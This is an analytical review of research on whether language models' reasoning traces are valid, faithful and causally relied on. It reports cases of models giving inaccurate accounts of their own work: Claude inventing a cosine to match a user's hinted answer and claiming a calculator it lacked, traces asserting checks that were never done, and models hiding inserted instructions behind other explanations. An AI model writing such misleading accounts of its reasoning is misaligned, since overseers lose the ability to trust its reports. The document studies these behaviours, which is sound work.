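Some researchers use "faithful" almost entirely for validity. A grading prompt in *Learning to Reason via Mixture-of-Thought for Logical Reasoning* (2025) requires the steps of a faithful rationale to be grounded in the premises and to apply valid rules. It lists reversing a conditional as an error. By this standard, a trace that reads "All cats are carnivores. Fae is a carnivore. So Fae is a cat" would be unfaithful even if the model had reasoned exactly that way.

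### From a wrong step to an unstated route

An invalid step can be evidence of unfaithfulness when the final answer is right. Barez and colleagues describe a trace that calculates the hypotenuse as 16 and later adds "the hypotenuse length of 13" to the other sides. Using 16 would give 5 + 12 + 16 = 33. The model used 13, so that number must have come from somewhere the trace doesn't mention.

Arcuschin and colleagues call this kind of argument "proof by contradiction". They assume that the model did what it wrote and look for a conflict with that assumption. The argument needs five conditions:

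1. A step is wrong.
2. The written argument for the answer uses that step.
3. The trace never withdraws the step or gives another argument.
4. The final answer is right.
5. Following the written argument, mistake included, would lead to a different answer.

If all five conditions hold, the written steps can't be the whole process that produced the answer. The second condition concerns the written text, not whether the model causally relied on it. If the model's answer had actually depended on the 16, it would have been 33.

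Even then, we can conclude only a little. The model may have had the 13 and miswritten it once, so the rest of the trace could be accurate. Or it may have reread the earlier text. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) distinguishes errors in copying a number from errors in calculating one, and predicts that models will recover from copying errors most often because the correct number is still in the earlier text. A trace that miscopies a leg as 11 and later uses 12 omits only the step of rereading the question.

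### Where the argument fails

The fifth condition is the easiest to overlook. Suppose a trace gives c = 14 instead of 13 and then wrongly adds 5 + 12 + 14 to get 30. The errors cancel, so the final answer is still correct. If the model really made both errors, the trace is an accurate report of its work.

Wrong reasoning can reach a right answer in many other ways. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had four people examine correct answers from a 4-billion-parameter model that had been rewarded only for its final answers. They sorted the flaws into six kinds.

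| Flaw | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked condition | Dividing by x without ruling out x = 0 | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancelling the 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4 | 22 |
| Generalising from a few cases | Testing n = 1, 2 and 3 and concluding "true for all n" | 21 |
| Miracle step | Writing the right value after confused steps that don't lead to it | 21 |
| Unproven assumption | Assuming that the triangle is equilateral | 18 |
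| Irrelevant error | Finding x = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for \|x\| | 15 |

Only the 21 miracle steps, 16% of the 131 flaws, leave the right answer unexplained. In every other kind of flaw, the written steps lead to that answer. The model may still have reached it another way, but the flaw doesn't show that it did.

The argument is also stronger when a model is unlikely to get the right answer by luck. Bad reasoning will often reach the right answer to a yes-or-no question, but it seldom will on AIME, where the answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999.

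An ungrounded step gives even less reason than an invalid one to suspect that the model reached its answer through reasoning missing from the trace. *GRACE* (2026) describes cases in which a model ignored the supplied documents and happened to reach the right answer using a memorised fact. If the trace includes that fact, the step may accurately describe what the model relied on.

### Mistakes that disappear

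Arcuschin and colleagues looked for *restoration errors*, in which a model makes a mistake in one step and later corrects it without acknowledging the mistake. They tested five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on about 23,000 problems from GSM8K (primary-school maths), MATH (competition maths), and the maths and physics parts of MMLU, a multiple-choice test. Each model answered each problem once in numbered steps, with no planted hints or edits.

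Another copy of Claude 3.5 Sonnet then checked the answers and the individual steps. It labelled a mistake "unused" if the answer didn't use it, "incorrect" if later steps openly relied on it, and "unfaithful" if a later step corrected it without saying so. Finally, it re-examined each step it had labelled unfaithful.

On MATH, the share of correct answers with a restoration error ranged from 0.44% for DeepSeek V3 to 2.07% for Llama 3.3 70B. On GSM8K, it was never above 0.12%. Barez and colleagues, citing an earlier version of this research, say that such errors appear "frequently" in multi-step maths problems, but these figures don't support that claim.

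Some of the published examples also don't fit the definition. In one, Llama writes that a javelin thrower must stand at least one foot outside a dragon's range to be safe. According to the checker's comment, the solution never uses this claim again, so the label should have been "unused". In another, DeepSeek calculates a negative price for a banana. Its correction isn't silent, because it writes that the question probably contains an error and that it will use the positive value.

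A third example fails the condition that the trace contain no other argument. Claude has to work out how much earlier Bernadette should leave than Wayne. It first writes that she must leave 9 minutes before he arrives. It then adds her 16-minute drive to the 5-minute gap she wants, gets 21 minutes, and subtracts his 4-minute drive to reach the right answer, 17. Claude never withdraws the 9, but the trace contains a complete and correct calculation. These examples all come from GSM8K, which supplied few of the cases, so they don't show how many of the MATH cases are mislabelled.

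Arcuschin and colleagues now present this experiment under the heading "Negative Results". They found no restoration errors beyond cases of likely contamination, where the model had probably seen the problem in training. Contamination doesn't make such a trace any more faithful, because a model that recalls an answer and writes faulty working around it hasn't stated how it got the answer. But contamination does limit what we can conclude about new problems, where the model has no answer to recall.

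### Illogical shortcuts

Arcuschin and colleagues' second experiment used much harder problems, from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition. They started with 326 problems that had solutions and kept the 215 for which a right answer would be strong evidence of a correct solution. They tested three pairs of models, each made up of an ordinary model and a "thinking" model, which reasons at length before it replies.

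An *unfaithful illogical shortcut* is a clearly illogical step that makes a problem easier, that the model never acknowledges, and that it calls illogical when asked in a separate conversation. To find candidates, the researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet answer eight yes-or-no questions about every step, including whether the answer uses the step, whether the other steps would be a valid argument without it, whether the deduction is obviously invalid, and whether the model ever takes it back. One of the researchers then reviewed every solution with a step that got all eight expected answers.

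| Model | Correct answers | With a confirmed shortcut | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 69 | 13 | 18.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 114 | 5 | 4.4% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 81 | 3 | 3.7% |
| DeepSeek R1, thinking | 172 | 2 | 1.2% |
| Qwen 72B | 41 | 10 | 24.4% |
| QwQ 32B, thinking | 115 | 1 | 0.9% |

The paper itself gives 8.70% for Qwen 72B and 2.44% for QwQ. Those figures equal 10/115 and 1/41, so the paper appears to have swapped the two models' totals. Swapping them back makes the thinking model's advantage much larger for this pair.

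The human review was necessary. When Claude applied the same questions to real solutions from the International Mathematical Olympiad, it flagged 73 of 2,817 steps (2.6%) as shortcuts. The rate for Qwen 72B's solutions was only a little over twice as high, at 28 of 476 steps (5.9%). Arcuschin and colleagues suspect the olympiad solutions are so brief that sound steps look like jumps.

The eight questions don't cover whether the flawed step would itself lead to the right answer. The reviewer had to judge which errors were "lucky mistakes", and one of the paper's main examples shows how hard that is. The problem is to find the sum of 2ᵃ/(3ᵇ5ᶜ) over all whole numbers a, b and c that can be the sides of a triangle. Claude began with the sum over all positive whole numbers and wrote that 2 + 4 + 8 + … = −2, applying the formula for a geometric series to a series that grows without limit. It then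 gave the right answer, 17/21.

But the same bad formula, used consistently, produces that answer. It gives −1/4 for the sum over all triples. Subtracting the triples in which one side is too long, for each side in turn, gives

−1/4 + 4/3 − 3/14 − 5/84 = 17/21.

This works because the infinite parts are in both the total and the amount subtracted, so they cancel in the algebra. If Claude solved the problem this way, its trace is invalid but could be an accurate account of what it did.

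Another example is better evidence of unfaithfulness. The problem is to find every n for which the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive whole numbers. Claude found a solution for n = 1, tried one combination for n = 2, and concluded "after careful examination of the constraints" that no larger n works. The answer is right, and generalising from one failed attempt may be an honest guess. But the trace contains no careful examination, so the claim to have made one is false unless the model did it without writing it down.

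### Memory, knowledge or luck

This last problem comes from the December 2024 Putnam, held after Claude 3.7 Sonnet's training data ended. Arcuschin and colleagues used ten problems from that exam to test whether shortcuts depend on memorised answers. Claude flagged 17 shortcuts in its own correct solutions, and the reviewer confirmed 14. (The paper reports 91 correct solutions from five attempts at each problem, but ten problems would give only 50 attempts, so one of these numbers is wrong.)

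The result suggests that models take shortcuts on new problems too. But it also removes the simplest explanation for the right answer, which is that the model recalled it. Without recall, the model either left some of its reasoning out of the trace or guessed well from what it wrote. If it guessed, the trace may be faithful.

Arcuschin and colleagues also asked whether the models knew that their steps were illogical. In separate conversations, Claude 3.7 Sonnet without thinking flagged an illogical step in all 13 of its solutions with confirmed shortcuts. But it also flagged 40 of its 56 other correct solutions, so its verdict is weak evidence. A model may also detect an error while grading a solution even if it missed the error while writing.

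At least some of the original 13 solutions were probably bad arguments that reached the right answer by luck. When Claude attempted each of those problems twice more, it took a shortcut in 17 of the 26 attempts, and only 5 of those 17 reached the right answer. Of the 9 attempts without a shortcut, 8 were right. If Claude had been finding the answers by a route it didn't write down, the shortcuts should have done less harm.

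When Arcuschin and colleagues used a stronger checker, Claude Sonnet 4.6, it flagged many more solutions, including 17 of DeepSeek R1's instead of 2. The thinking models still did better than the others. These larger counts are not directly comparable with the confirmed shortcuts, because only the confirmed shortcuts went through human review.

### Errors in newer models

Mang and colleagues found that newer models sometimes reach correct answers through flawed reasoning, although they chose problems likely to produce this result. They selected 32 problems on which every correct answer from their small model had come from flawed reasoning. On these, 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct answers and 11 of Claude Sonnet 4's 26 had flawed reasoning.

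They also tested whether the small model could reach the answers without written reasoning. They made it give only a final answer and looked at its 64 most likely candidates. The right answer was among them for 83% of the problems with miracle steps and 63% of those with other flaws. This is some evidence that miracle steps come from recall. It would be stronger with fewer candidates, because a model can include the right answer among 64 without ranking it first.

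Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, studied GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions. Physicists and AI reviewers looked for the first false step in each of the 237 solutions. Of the 154 solutions with the right answer, 24 contained an error:

- Eight errors were in exploratory passages, or the model explicitly repaired them.
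- Seven were in side claims.
- Seven were numerical or algebraic slips that didn't affect the answer.
- Two were in the argument for the answer.

In the last two cases, the model reached the right answer by luck. In one, it had to say whether a violin's resonance frequency rises or falls when a mute is added. It argued that the frequency falls because the amplitude falls. Amplitude is the wrong quantity, but the frequency does fall, because the mute adds mass. In the other case, the model had to count how many values lie below 14. It wrongly claimed that two of them, about 11.79 and 11.85, were identical, but its count was right because both are below 14.

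None of these categories meets all five conditions, so no error in this set shows that a model used an unstated route. Yeadon and colleagues sorted the errors for a different purpose, and 24 is a small sample. Still, it seems we can rarely infer unfaithfulness from invalidity when nobody has planted a hint or edited the trace.

### Why the wrong answers are missing

Arcuschin and colleagues searched for shortcuts only in solutions with right answers, to avoid counting plain mistakes. The trace that ends in 34 shows why, because its written steps lead exactly to the answer the model gave, and a genuine mistake in them looks the same as an invented one.

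This choice leaves out every unfaithful trace with a wrong answer, such as one in which a model works backwards from the professor's 34. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* found no consistent link between its measures of unfaithfulness and whether answers were right. The choice may also let in some faithful traces that reached the right answer by luck. The shares in the Putnam table are therefore not estimates of how often these models are unfaithful.

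### Discounting an answer or certifying it

Arcuschin and colleagues conclude that traces are more useful for discounting unreliable answers than for certifying correct ones, because a trace may omit something crucial. An invalid step is a reason to discount an answer whether or not the trace is faithful, because the argument given for the answer then doesn't support it.

A reader can discount an answer without concluding that it is false. Of the 107 physics solutions with an error, 24 (22%) still had the right answer, compared with all 130 error-free solutions. Part of this gap is unavoidable, because a solution with a wrong answer must contain a false statement.

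The second half is too strong for mathematical proofs, but it holds for reasoning that an omitted fact could overturn, such as medical diagnosis.

Someone trying to improve the model, rather than judge a single answer, can learn more from a faithful but invalid trace than from a polished but unfaithful one. The line "c = 5 + 12 = 17" shows the mistake, which is adding the legs to get the hypotenuse. If the model reasons this way, it will also give 36 cm as the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 7 cm and 11 cm.

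## Can a model rely on a trace that is neither valid nor faithful?

Suppose again that the triangle question includes the remark "A professor thinks the answer is 34," and the model works backwards. It subtracts 5 and 12 from 34, writes "c = 5 + 12 = 17" as if it had calculated the hypotenuse, and adds the three sides to get 34. This trace is neither valid nor faithful, but the model may still use the 17. If researchers change the 17 in the trace to 18 and the model answers 35, the answer depended on the invented step.

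Barez and colleagues describe a similar case where the prompt for the same triangle includes the false hint "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm". A model may copy this line as its last step and answer 32 without mentioning the hint. They count this as a failure of causal dependence, because the written steps are not the fundamental reason for the answer. They are right that the error started with the hint, but the model may have read the 32 from the line it had just copied. In that case, the hint influenced the answer through the trace, and the answer depended on both. Only an experiment can show whether this happened.

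### Working backwards from a planted 4

The best-known real case comes from Anthropic. Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked to find the cosine of 23,423 and multiply it by 5, and the user claimed to have worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The correct answer is about 3.78, since the cosine of 23,423 radians is about 0.755. Claude can't easily calculate a cosine like this. It wrote that the cosine was 0.8, the number that gives 4 when multiplied by 5.

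The researchers traced the internal features that led to the 0.8. Features for the suggested 4 combined with features for the coming multiplication by 5, so the model was in effect dividing 4 by 5. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model moved away from 0.8. When they changed the suggested answer, the reasoning consistently ended at the new one. On an easier problem that required the square root of 64, Claude got 8 no matter what the user suggested.

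The trace is therefore both invalid and unfaithful. It gives the wrong value for the cosine and presents that value as calculated, when it came from the user's 4. The next step, 5 × 0.8 = 4, is correct, so a checker that redid only the multiplication would find no error.

We can be less sure that Claude relied on this trace. The experiments show how Claude got from the 4 to the 0.8, but not how it got from the 0.8 to its final answer. The user's 4 was still in the prompt, so Claude could have copied it. Changing the 0.8 to 0.6 would help settle this. An answer of 3 would show that Claude used the written number, and an answer of 4 would suggest that it didn't.

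Claude's response to the same problem without a hint may be a better example of reliance. Claude claimed to use a calculator, which it didn't have, and wrote down a value for the cosine. The researchers found no sign that it had calculated anything, although their method can miss some computation. With no suggested answer to copy, Claude's final answer probably depended on the made-up cosine.

Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) found such motivated reasoning in several families of models, using multiple-choice questions with planted hints. Probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's internal activations, could predict motivated reasoning before the model wrote the first word of its trace. Even when the hint has an effect this early, the model may still rely on the trace to reach the hinted answer, as the indirect effects measured by Zaman and Srivastava suggest.

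### Mazes with a trace that a program can check

A different kind of experiment controls what a model learns to write. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid, in *Beyond Semantics*. The model receives the positions of the walls, start and goal. It writes a trace and then a plan, which is a sequence of moves up, down, left or right. A plan is correct if it reaches the goal without entering a wall, even if a shorter path exists.

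The training traces came from A*, a standard algorithm for finding shortest paths. A* keeps an *open list* of cells to explore and a *closed list* of cells it has finished. It gives each cell a total g + h, where g is the number of steps from the start and h is an estimate of the steps left to the goal, calculated here as the horizontal plus vertical distance, ignoring walls. A* repeatedly moves the open cell with the lowest total to the closed list and adds that cell's free neighbours to the open list, until it moves the goal to the closed list.

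Each line of a trace records one of these operations. If the start is at (1, 3) and the goal at (2, 5), a trace might begin with these two lines:

`close 1 3 c0 c3`

`create 1 4 c1 c2`

The first line closes the start cell, which is 0 steps from the start (g = 0) and an estimated 3 steps from the goal (h = 3). The second line adds a neighbouring cell to the open list, with g = 1 and h = 2.

Valmeekam and colleagues wrote a checker that replays every operation on its own two lists. It rejects a trace for any of these errors:

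- A line doesn't have the right form.
- An operation refers to a wall.
- The trace adds a cell that isn't next to the one it has just closed.
- It closes a cell that isn't on the open list.
- It uses a cell that it has already closed.
- It ends without closing the goal.
- The plan differs from the path that the trace leads to.

None of these errors covers closing an open cell that doesn't have the lowest total, so a trace can pass without following A* exactly.

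### Training on the wrong maze's trace

The researchers trained one set of models on mazes from Wilson's algorithm, which have no loops, and another on mazes with randomly placed walls, which may have loops. Each training set had 500,000 mazes. In the *swapped* version, they shuffled the traces between mazes, so maze 1 might have the trace for maze 4, but each maze still had its own correct plan. A swapped trace looks like a proper A* search but contains no information about the maze the model has to solve.

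The table shows the results on 1,000 new mazes of the same kind that each model had trained on.

| Training mazes | Training traces | Correct plans | Valid traces among correct plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | None | 10.0% | – |
| Wilson | True | 79.9% | 97.7% |
| Wilson | Swapped | 83.3% | 0% |
| Random walls | True | 56.2% | 81.1% |
| Random walls | Swapped | 89.1% | 0% |

The swapped models never wrote a valid trace, yet they found at least as many correct plans as the models trained on true traces. They also did better on unfamiliar, cave-like mazes. The random-wall model solved 95.4% of these after training on swapped traces and 62.1% after training on true ones. The Wilson models solved 11.7% and 0.0%, respectively. When the researchers shuffled the traces differently, or retrained the random-wall models from different initial weights, the swapped models still did better on mazes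 of the kind they had trained on.

Next, they trained the models further with reinforcement learning on 10,000 more mazes, which improved the plans in every case.

| Training mazes | Training traces | Correct plans, before and after | Valid traces among correct plans, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | True | 79.9% → 89.6% | 97.1% → 98.2% |
| Wilson | Swapped | 83.3% → 99.5% | 0% → 0% |
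| Random walls | True | 56.2% → 89.1% | 81.1% → 43.4% |
| Random walls | Swapped | 89.1% → 98.5% | 0% → 0% |

(The paper gives the Wilson model's starting validity as 97.7% in one place and 97.1% in another.)

In the third row, the model produced a correct plan with a valid trace for about 46% of the mazes before reinforcement learning, and a correct plan with an invalid trace for about 11%. Afterwards, these shares were about 39% and 50%, so the whole improvement came from correct plans that followed invalid traces. Reinforcement learning does not always reduce validity. Validity rose slightly in the Wilson model. In a smaller experiment, it rose from 84.9% to 91.9% when a quarter of the training traces were swapped, but fell when half or three-quarters were.

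An invalid trace in this study may still be related to the maze. The checker rejects a trace for a single error, so a trace with one missing line fails just as a search of a different maze would. In 18% of the random-wall model's responses before reinforcement learning, and in 40% afterwards, the first error was closing a cell that wasn't on the open list. The model may have been leaving out lines it no longer needed, or its traces may have lost their connection with the maze. The error counts can't distinguish between these explanations.

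Validity also fell on harder problems. The researchers trained another model on 50,000 Wilson mazes whose A* traces were between 1,000 and 3,500 tokens long. On new mazes in that range, 67.8% of its plans were correct, and 87.9% of the correct plans had valid traces. On mazes that needed 4,000 to 4,500 tokens, 16.2% of its plans were correct, and 51.8% of those had valid traces.

### What the swapped traces show

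Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that any help traces give doesn't come from the meaning a reader would find in them. They also report a "pronounced lack of correlation" between correct solutions and valid traces, which is too strong a claim for the Wilson model. For familiar mazes, 97.7% of its correct plans had valid traces, only 2.3 points short of the 100% the paper says we should see if validity reliably predicts success. Across all five kinds of test maze, 42.6% of the model's traces had no error, and the paper's other figures imply that nearly all of these came with a correct plan, though this is partly true by definition because the checker rejects a trace that doesn't match the plan.

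The claim fits the random-wall model better, at least after reinforcement learning. The validity of its traces before that training is less clear. For a second run from different initial weights, the paper lists validity among correct plans as 58.9%. But every validity figure in that row is just below the share of correct plans, so these figures are probably shares of all mazes. In that case, about 91% of correct plans would have valid traces.

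A more basic problem is that these experiments compare ways of training a model, whereas causal reliance concerns how a trained model produces its answer. Training on traces could improve a model's plans even if those plans don't depend on the content of the trace it writes. Predicting A* operations might teach the network which cells are next to each other, and it could use that to plan directly. Or the extra tokens, regardless of their content, might give it more computation before it writes the plan. In either case, the swapped model would not be relying on the content of an invalid trace.

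To find out, researchers could let the trained model write its trace, then replace it before the model writes the plan. If the plan stays the same when they substitute the trace of an unrelated maze, the plan doesn't depend on the trace's content. If it stays the same even when they remove the trace, the model doesn't need the text. To test whether a model reads its route from the trace, they could take a maze with two routes, rewrite the trace so that it leads to the other route, and see whether the plan switches. This test needs mazes with loops, because a Wilson maze has only one direct route between any two cells.

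*Beyond Semantics* doesn't report such an intervention. Its closest evidence is that some plans didn't match their traces. In 8.2% of the Wilson model's responses and 6.7% of the random-wall model's, the trace followed the rules of A* but the plan took a different path. These models evidently didn't always take the plan directly from the trace. A mismatch alone doesn't show whether the trace still influenced the plan, or how the model produced the plans that did match.

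The paper's test on a larger model also weakens the general conclusion. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a pretrained language model with 8 billion parameters, on 50,000 Wilson mazes.

| Fine-tuning | Wilson mazes | Mazes with long corridors (unfamiliar) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Plans only | 99.7% | 78.2% |
| True traces and plans | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Swapped traces and plans | 98.0% | 76.6% |

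Valmeekam and colleagues say these results are largely consistent with their others and note that training on swapped traces greatly improved on the untrained model. But training on plans alone did slightly better, so the swapped traces added nothing. True traces helped by 21 points on the long-corridor mazes. The researchers suggest that Qwen may already have been able to solve mazes and needed only to learn the format. That would explain why plans alone were enough for the familiar mazes, but not why only true traces helped with the unfamiliar ones. On the cave-like mazes, plans alone did best at 61.5%, followed by true traces at 53.4% and swapped traces at 38.1%.

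*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026), a later study of maths problems, also found that swapped traces didn't help. Models trained on them did slightly worse than models trained without traces.

The maze study supports a narrower claim, which Valmeekam and colleagues also make, that the text a model writes before an answer doesn't have to mean what it appears to mean. A swapped trace is invalid. It also can't be a faithful account of how the model found the plan, because it describes a search of a different maze. We don't know whether the model relied on the trace.

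### Invalid examples in the prompt

Researchers studied a similar question earlier, when it was common to put a few worked examples in the prompt to get a model to write out its reasoning. In *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Wang, Min and colleagues (2022) tested what happens when the reasoning in those examples is wrong. One example is about two sisters who have 32 and 42 chocolates and eat 35. The valid version adds 32 and 42 to get 74, then subtracts 35 to get 39. The invalid version subtracts 32 from 42 to get 10, adds 35 to get 45, then subtracts 6, a number that appears nowhere in the question, to get 39.

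They tried both versions on InstructGPT, a model from 2022, with 800 primary-school problems from GSM8K.

| Examples in the prompt | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Answers only | 15.4% |
| Valid reasoning | 48.5% |
| Invalid reasoning | 39.5% |
| Reasoning about something irrelevant | 11.0% |

Wang and colleagues report that prompting with examples of invalid reasoning retained over 80% of the performance achieved with valid examples. That figure is a share of the total score, which on GSM8K was 39.5 with invalid examples and 48.5 with valid ones. Invalid examples retained a smaller share, about 73%, of the improvement over examples with answers alone. Relevance mattered much more than validity, since examples with reasoning about the wrong people and numbers led to lower scores than examples with no reasoning.

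In *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains*, Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues (2023) tested the same idea on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 difficult tasks. One of their invalid examples reads, "If tomorrow is 11/12/2019, then today is 11/12/2018." On average, Codex, the model they tested, did nearly as well with such examples as with valid ones, and better than with examples that gave only answers. They also found errors in the published examples for at least three of the tasks. One published example replaces −41 with −61 without explanation, then incorrectly gives −61 × −3 as 123, which is the right answer to the original problem.

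The invalid steps in these studies were in the prompt's examples, not in the model's output, so the results don't show that models can reason well from invalid steps. The examples concern other questions, and the model still writes its own reasoning for the new one. When Wang and colleagues read that reasoning, they found that almost every correct answer followed from valid steps, even though the reasoning in the examples was invalid. InstructGPT had apparently learned to solve such problems in its earlier training and used the examples mainly as a guide to writing out relevant steps in a sensible order.

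Models with more training on these tasks depended even less on the examples. Flan-PaLM, which had already been trained on worked solutions to arithmetic and factual questions, performed about the same no matter how the researchers damaged the examples. Current reasoning models don't need examples to write long traces, so a more useful experiment is to damage the trace itself.

### Changing the trace before the answer

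*When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (2026) edited the traces of Qwen3 models that answer questions from supplied passages, then let each model answer with access to both the edited trace and the full passages. One edit replaced the correct answer in the trace with the title of an irrelevant passage. The paper used only questions that the model normally answered correctly.

On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one passage, this edit made 51.1% of the 4-billion-parameter model's answers wrong. Deleting a step made only 11.1% wrong, and rewording the trace about 3%. In 29.6% of the swapped cases, the model answered with the exact title the researchers had inserted. The edited trace is no longer valid, because its conclusion doesn't follow from the passages. The inserted title also doesn't come from the model's own reasoning. The model still often used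 the trace, but in nearly half the cases it gave the right answer, presumably because it could still find the evidence in the passages.

Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, inserted a bad reason as well as a bad conclusion. They asked three models 50 questions whose answers are lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, and almost always include a particular item (here Einstein). They then placed a sentence at the start of the model's trace and let the model continue. The *extreme* version was an order to leave out Einstein for being human, followed by "I HATE HUMAN." The *plausible* version gave the milder reason that pseudo-scientific groups had co-opted his name.

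| Model | Lists with the expected item, no insertion | After an extreme reason | After a plausible reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 26.4% | 43.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 8.1% | 7.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 7.8% | 13.9% |

The extreme reason can't justify the omission, because every other scientist on the list is human too, and it probably didn't cause the omission either. Qwen3-235B left out the expected item about equally often after both kinds of reason, so it seems to have followed the instruction to avoid the item and ignored the justification. DeepSeek-R1 responded more to the extreme version, but that version is also worded more forcefully. In these cases, the answer depended on text containing an invalid reason that was probably also the wrong explanation for the model's choice.

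This is stronger evidence of reliance than the maze study, because Hao and colleagues changed the trace and kept the question the same. However, they wrote the sentence themselves, and it works much like a command, which a model might follow more readily than invented arithmetic. The experiment shows that models can rely on a trace like this, but not how often they write one themselves and then use it.

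Hao and colleagues also asked the models why they had left out the item. When the inserted reason was extreme, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the inserted text in 5.1% of its replies, Qwen3-235B in 17.9% and Qwen3-8B in 1.0%. The models usually gave another explanation, such as wanting to include a range of scientific fields. The true rates may be somewhat higher, because the paper is inconsistent about when the researchers asked. It first says they asked only when the item was missing, but then counts follow-up replies for all 30,000 lists. If they asked every time, some replies came from models that had included the item and had nothing to acknowledge. The replies are also explanations after the fact, like Claude's account of how it added 36 and 59, and they show that asking a model about its answer is a poor way to find out whether it relied on its trace.

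## Do the three properties rise and fall together?

Properties with different definitions can still correlate in practice. If traces with valid steps were usually faithful too, an overseer could check the steps and infer that the trace was probably faithful. Researchers can look for such links by scoring the same traces for more than one property, or by training a model to improve one property and measuring the others. None of the studies cited here scores validity, faithfulness and causal reliance separately on the same traces.

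### Human labels for 1,183 traces

*FaithCoT-Bench* comes closest. It contains traces from Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash on questions about logic, algebra, biology and general facts. Two experts labelled each trace as faithful or unfaithful, discussed their disagreements, and discarded the traces they couldn't agree on.

| | Faithful | Unfaithful | Share unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|
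| Right answer | 605 | 185 | 23% |
| Wrong answer | 189 | 204 | 52% |

Traces with wrong answers were about twice as likely to get the "unfaithful" label. The correlation is modest (about 0.29), and it doesn't always hold between models. On the algebra questions, Qwen was more accurate than Llama (88.6% against 75.3%) but also had more unfaithful traces (26% against 22%).

The experts couldn't see the models' computation, so they judged faithfulness from the text. They called about 42% of the unfaithful traces unfaithful because the model seemed to have argued backwards from an answer, and the other 58% because of breaks in the reasoning, which overlap with invalid steps. Some of the link between wrong answers and "unfaithful" traces may therefore be a link between wrong answers and invalid steps.

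*FaithCoT-Bench* also ran reliance tests and two judge models on these traces, and measured how well each method found the ones labelled unfaithful. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged traces that were unfaithful) and recall (the share of unfaithful traces that the method flagged). The table averages the published scores over the 16 combinations of model and dataset.

| Method | What it tests | Average F1 |
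|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | – | 32 |
| Removing steps | Reliance | 36 |
| Cutting the trace short | Reliance | 41 |
| Inserting mistakes | Reliance | 45 |
| Judge that looks for errors in each step | Correctness of steps | 55 |
| Judge that assesses the whole trace | Faithfulness, from the text | 62 |

The reliance tests, which check whether a model used its trace, predicted these labels only slightly better than guessing. The judges had an advantage because they read the same text as the experts, and the step judge also got credit for finding breaks in the reasoning. Because these scores compare each method only with the human labels, they don't show how often a trace with an invalid step also had an answer that didn't depend on the trace.

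### Unfaithfulness and uncertainty

*Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, from November 2026, calculates unfaithfulness instead of asking people to label it. A language model first decides which earlier steps justify each later step and the answer. The method then uses the original model's token probabilities to measure two things: the influence S of the steps that justify a prediction, and the extra influence U of all the other earlier steps. The unfaithfulness score is

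U / (U + S).

In the triangle trace, the final answer needs only step 6, which adds up the sides. If step 6 has an influence of 0.9 on the answer and steps 1 to 5 add another 0.1, the answer's unfaithfulness is 0.1. The score measures whether a model's reliance on its steps matches the structure of the written argument. The score can miss a model that recalls the 30 directly from the question, because then no step has much influence and there is little to divide between U and S.

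The study tested five models on two sets of maths problems and one set of multi-step factual questions. An answer's unfaithfulness tended to rise with the model's uncertainty about it, with rank correlations from 0.33 to 0.80. Part of this link may be built into the measure, because once the justifying steps settle the answer, the other steps can have little influence on it. Unfaithfulness over the whole trace had no clear link with uncertainty about the answer.

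Neither score was consistently linked to correctness. The study reports Cliff's δ, which is 0 if wrong and right answers tend to have similar scores, and 1 if every wrong answer has a higher score than every right one. For Qwen3-30B, δ for the answer's unfaithfulness was −0.12 on both maths sets and 0.25 on the factual questions. For the whole trace, the signs were reversed, with δ at 0.19 and 0.15 on the maths sets and −0.18 on the factual questions.

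*FaithCoT-Bench* probably found a clearer link between faithfulness and correctness because its labels count broken reasoning as unfaithful. The main results of *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* don't include a score for validity, so they can't show whether unfaithful traces also have more invalid steps.

### Rewarding right answers

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) rewards only the final answer, so any change in the quality of the trace is a side effect. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* cites RFEval, a 2026 study by Han and colleagues, as finding that RLVR lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points while accuracy held steady. The citation doesn't explain how RFEval measured faithfulness, so the figure is hard to compare with others.

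Wen and colleagues took a more favourable view in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025). The two claims are compatible, since a trace could contain more correct steps but less information about how the model reached its answer.

In *CRoS*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma-3-4B on two kinds of puzzle and measured both effects. On five unfamiliar kinds of puzzle, answer rewards raised the share of right answers from 36.0% to 44.2%. The share of attempts with both a right answer and correct reasoning, according to a judge model, rose from 15.3% to 18.8%. In a separate test on 27 sets of problems, the share of traces that acknowledged an influential hint fell slightly, from 20.2% to 18.8%.

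These figures partly support Wen and colleagues, because correct reasoning became more common. But the share of right answers that had correct reasoning was about 42.5% both before training (15.3 / 36.0) and after it (18.8 / 44.2). The trained model got more answers right, but a right answer was no stronger evidence of correct reasoning than before.

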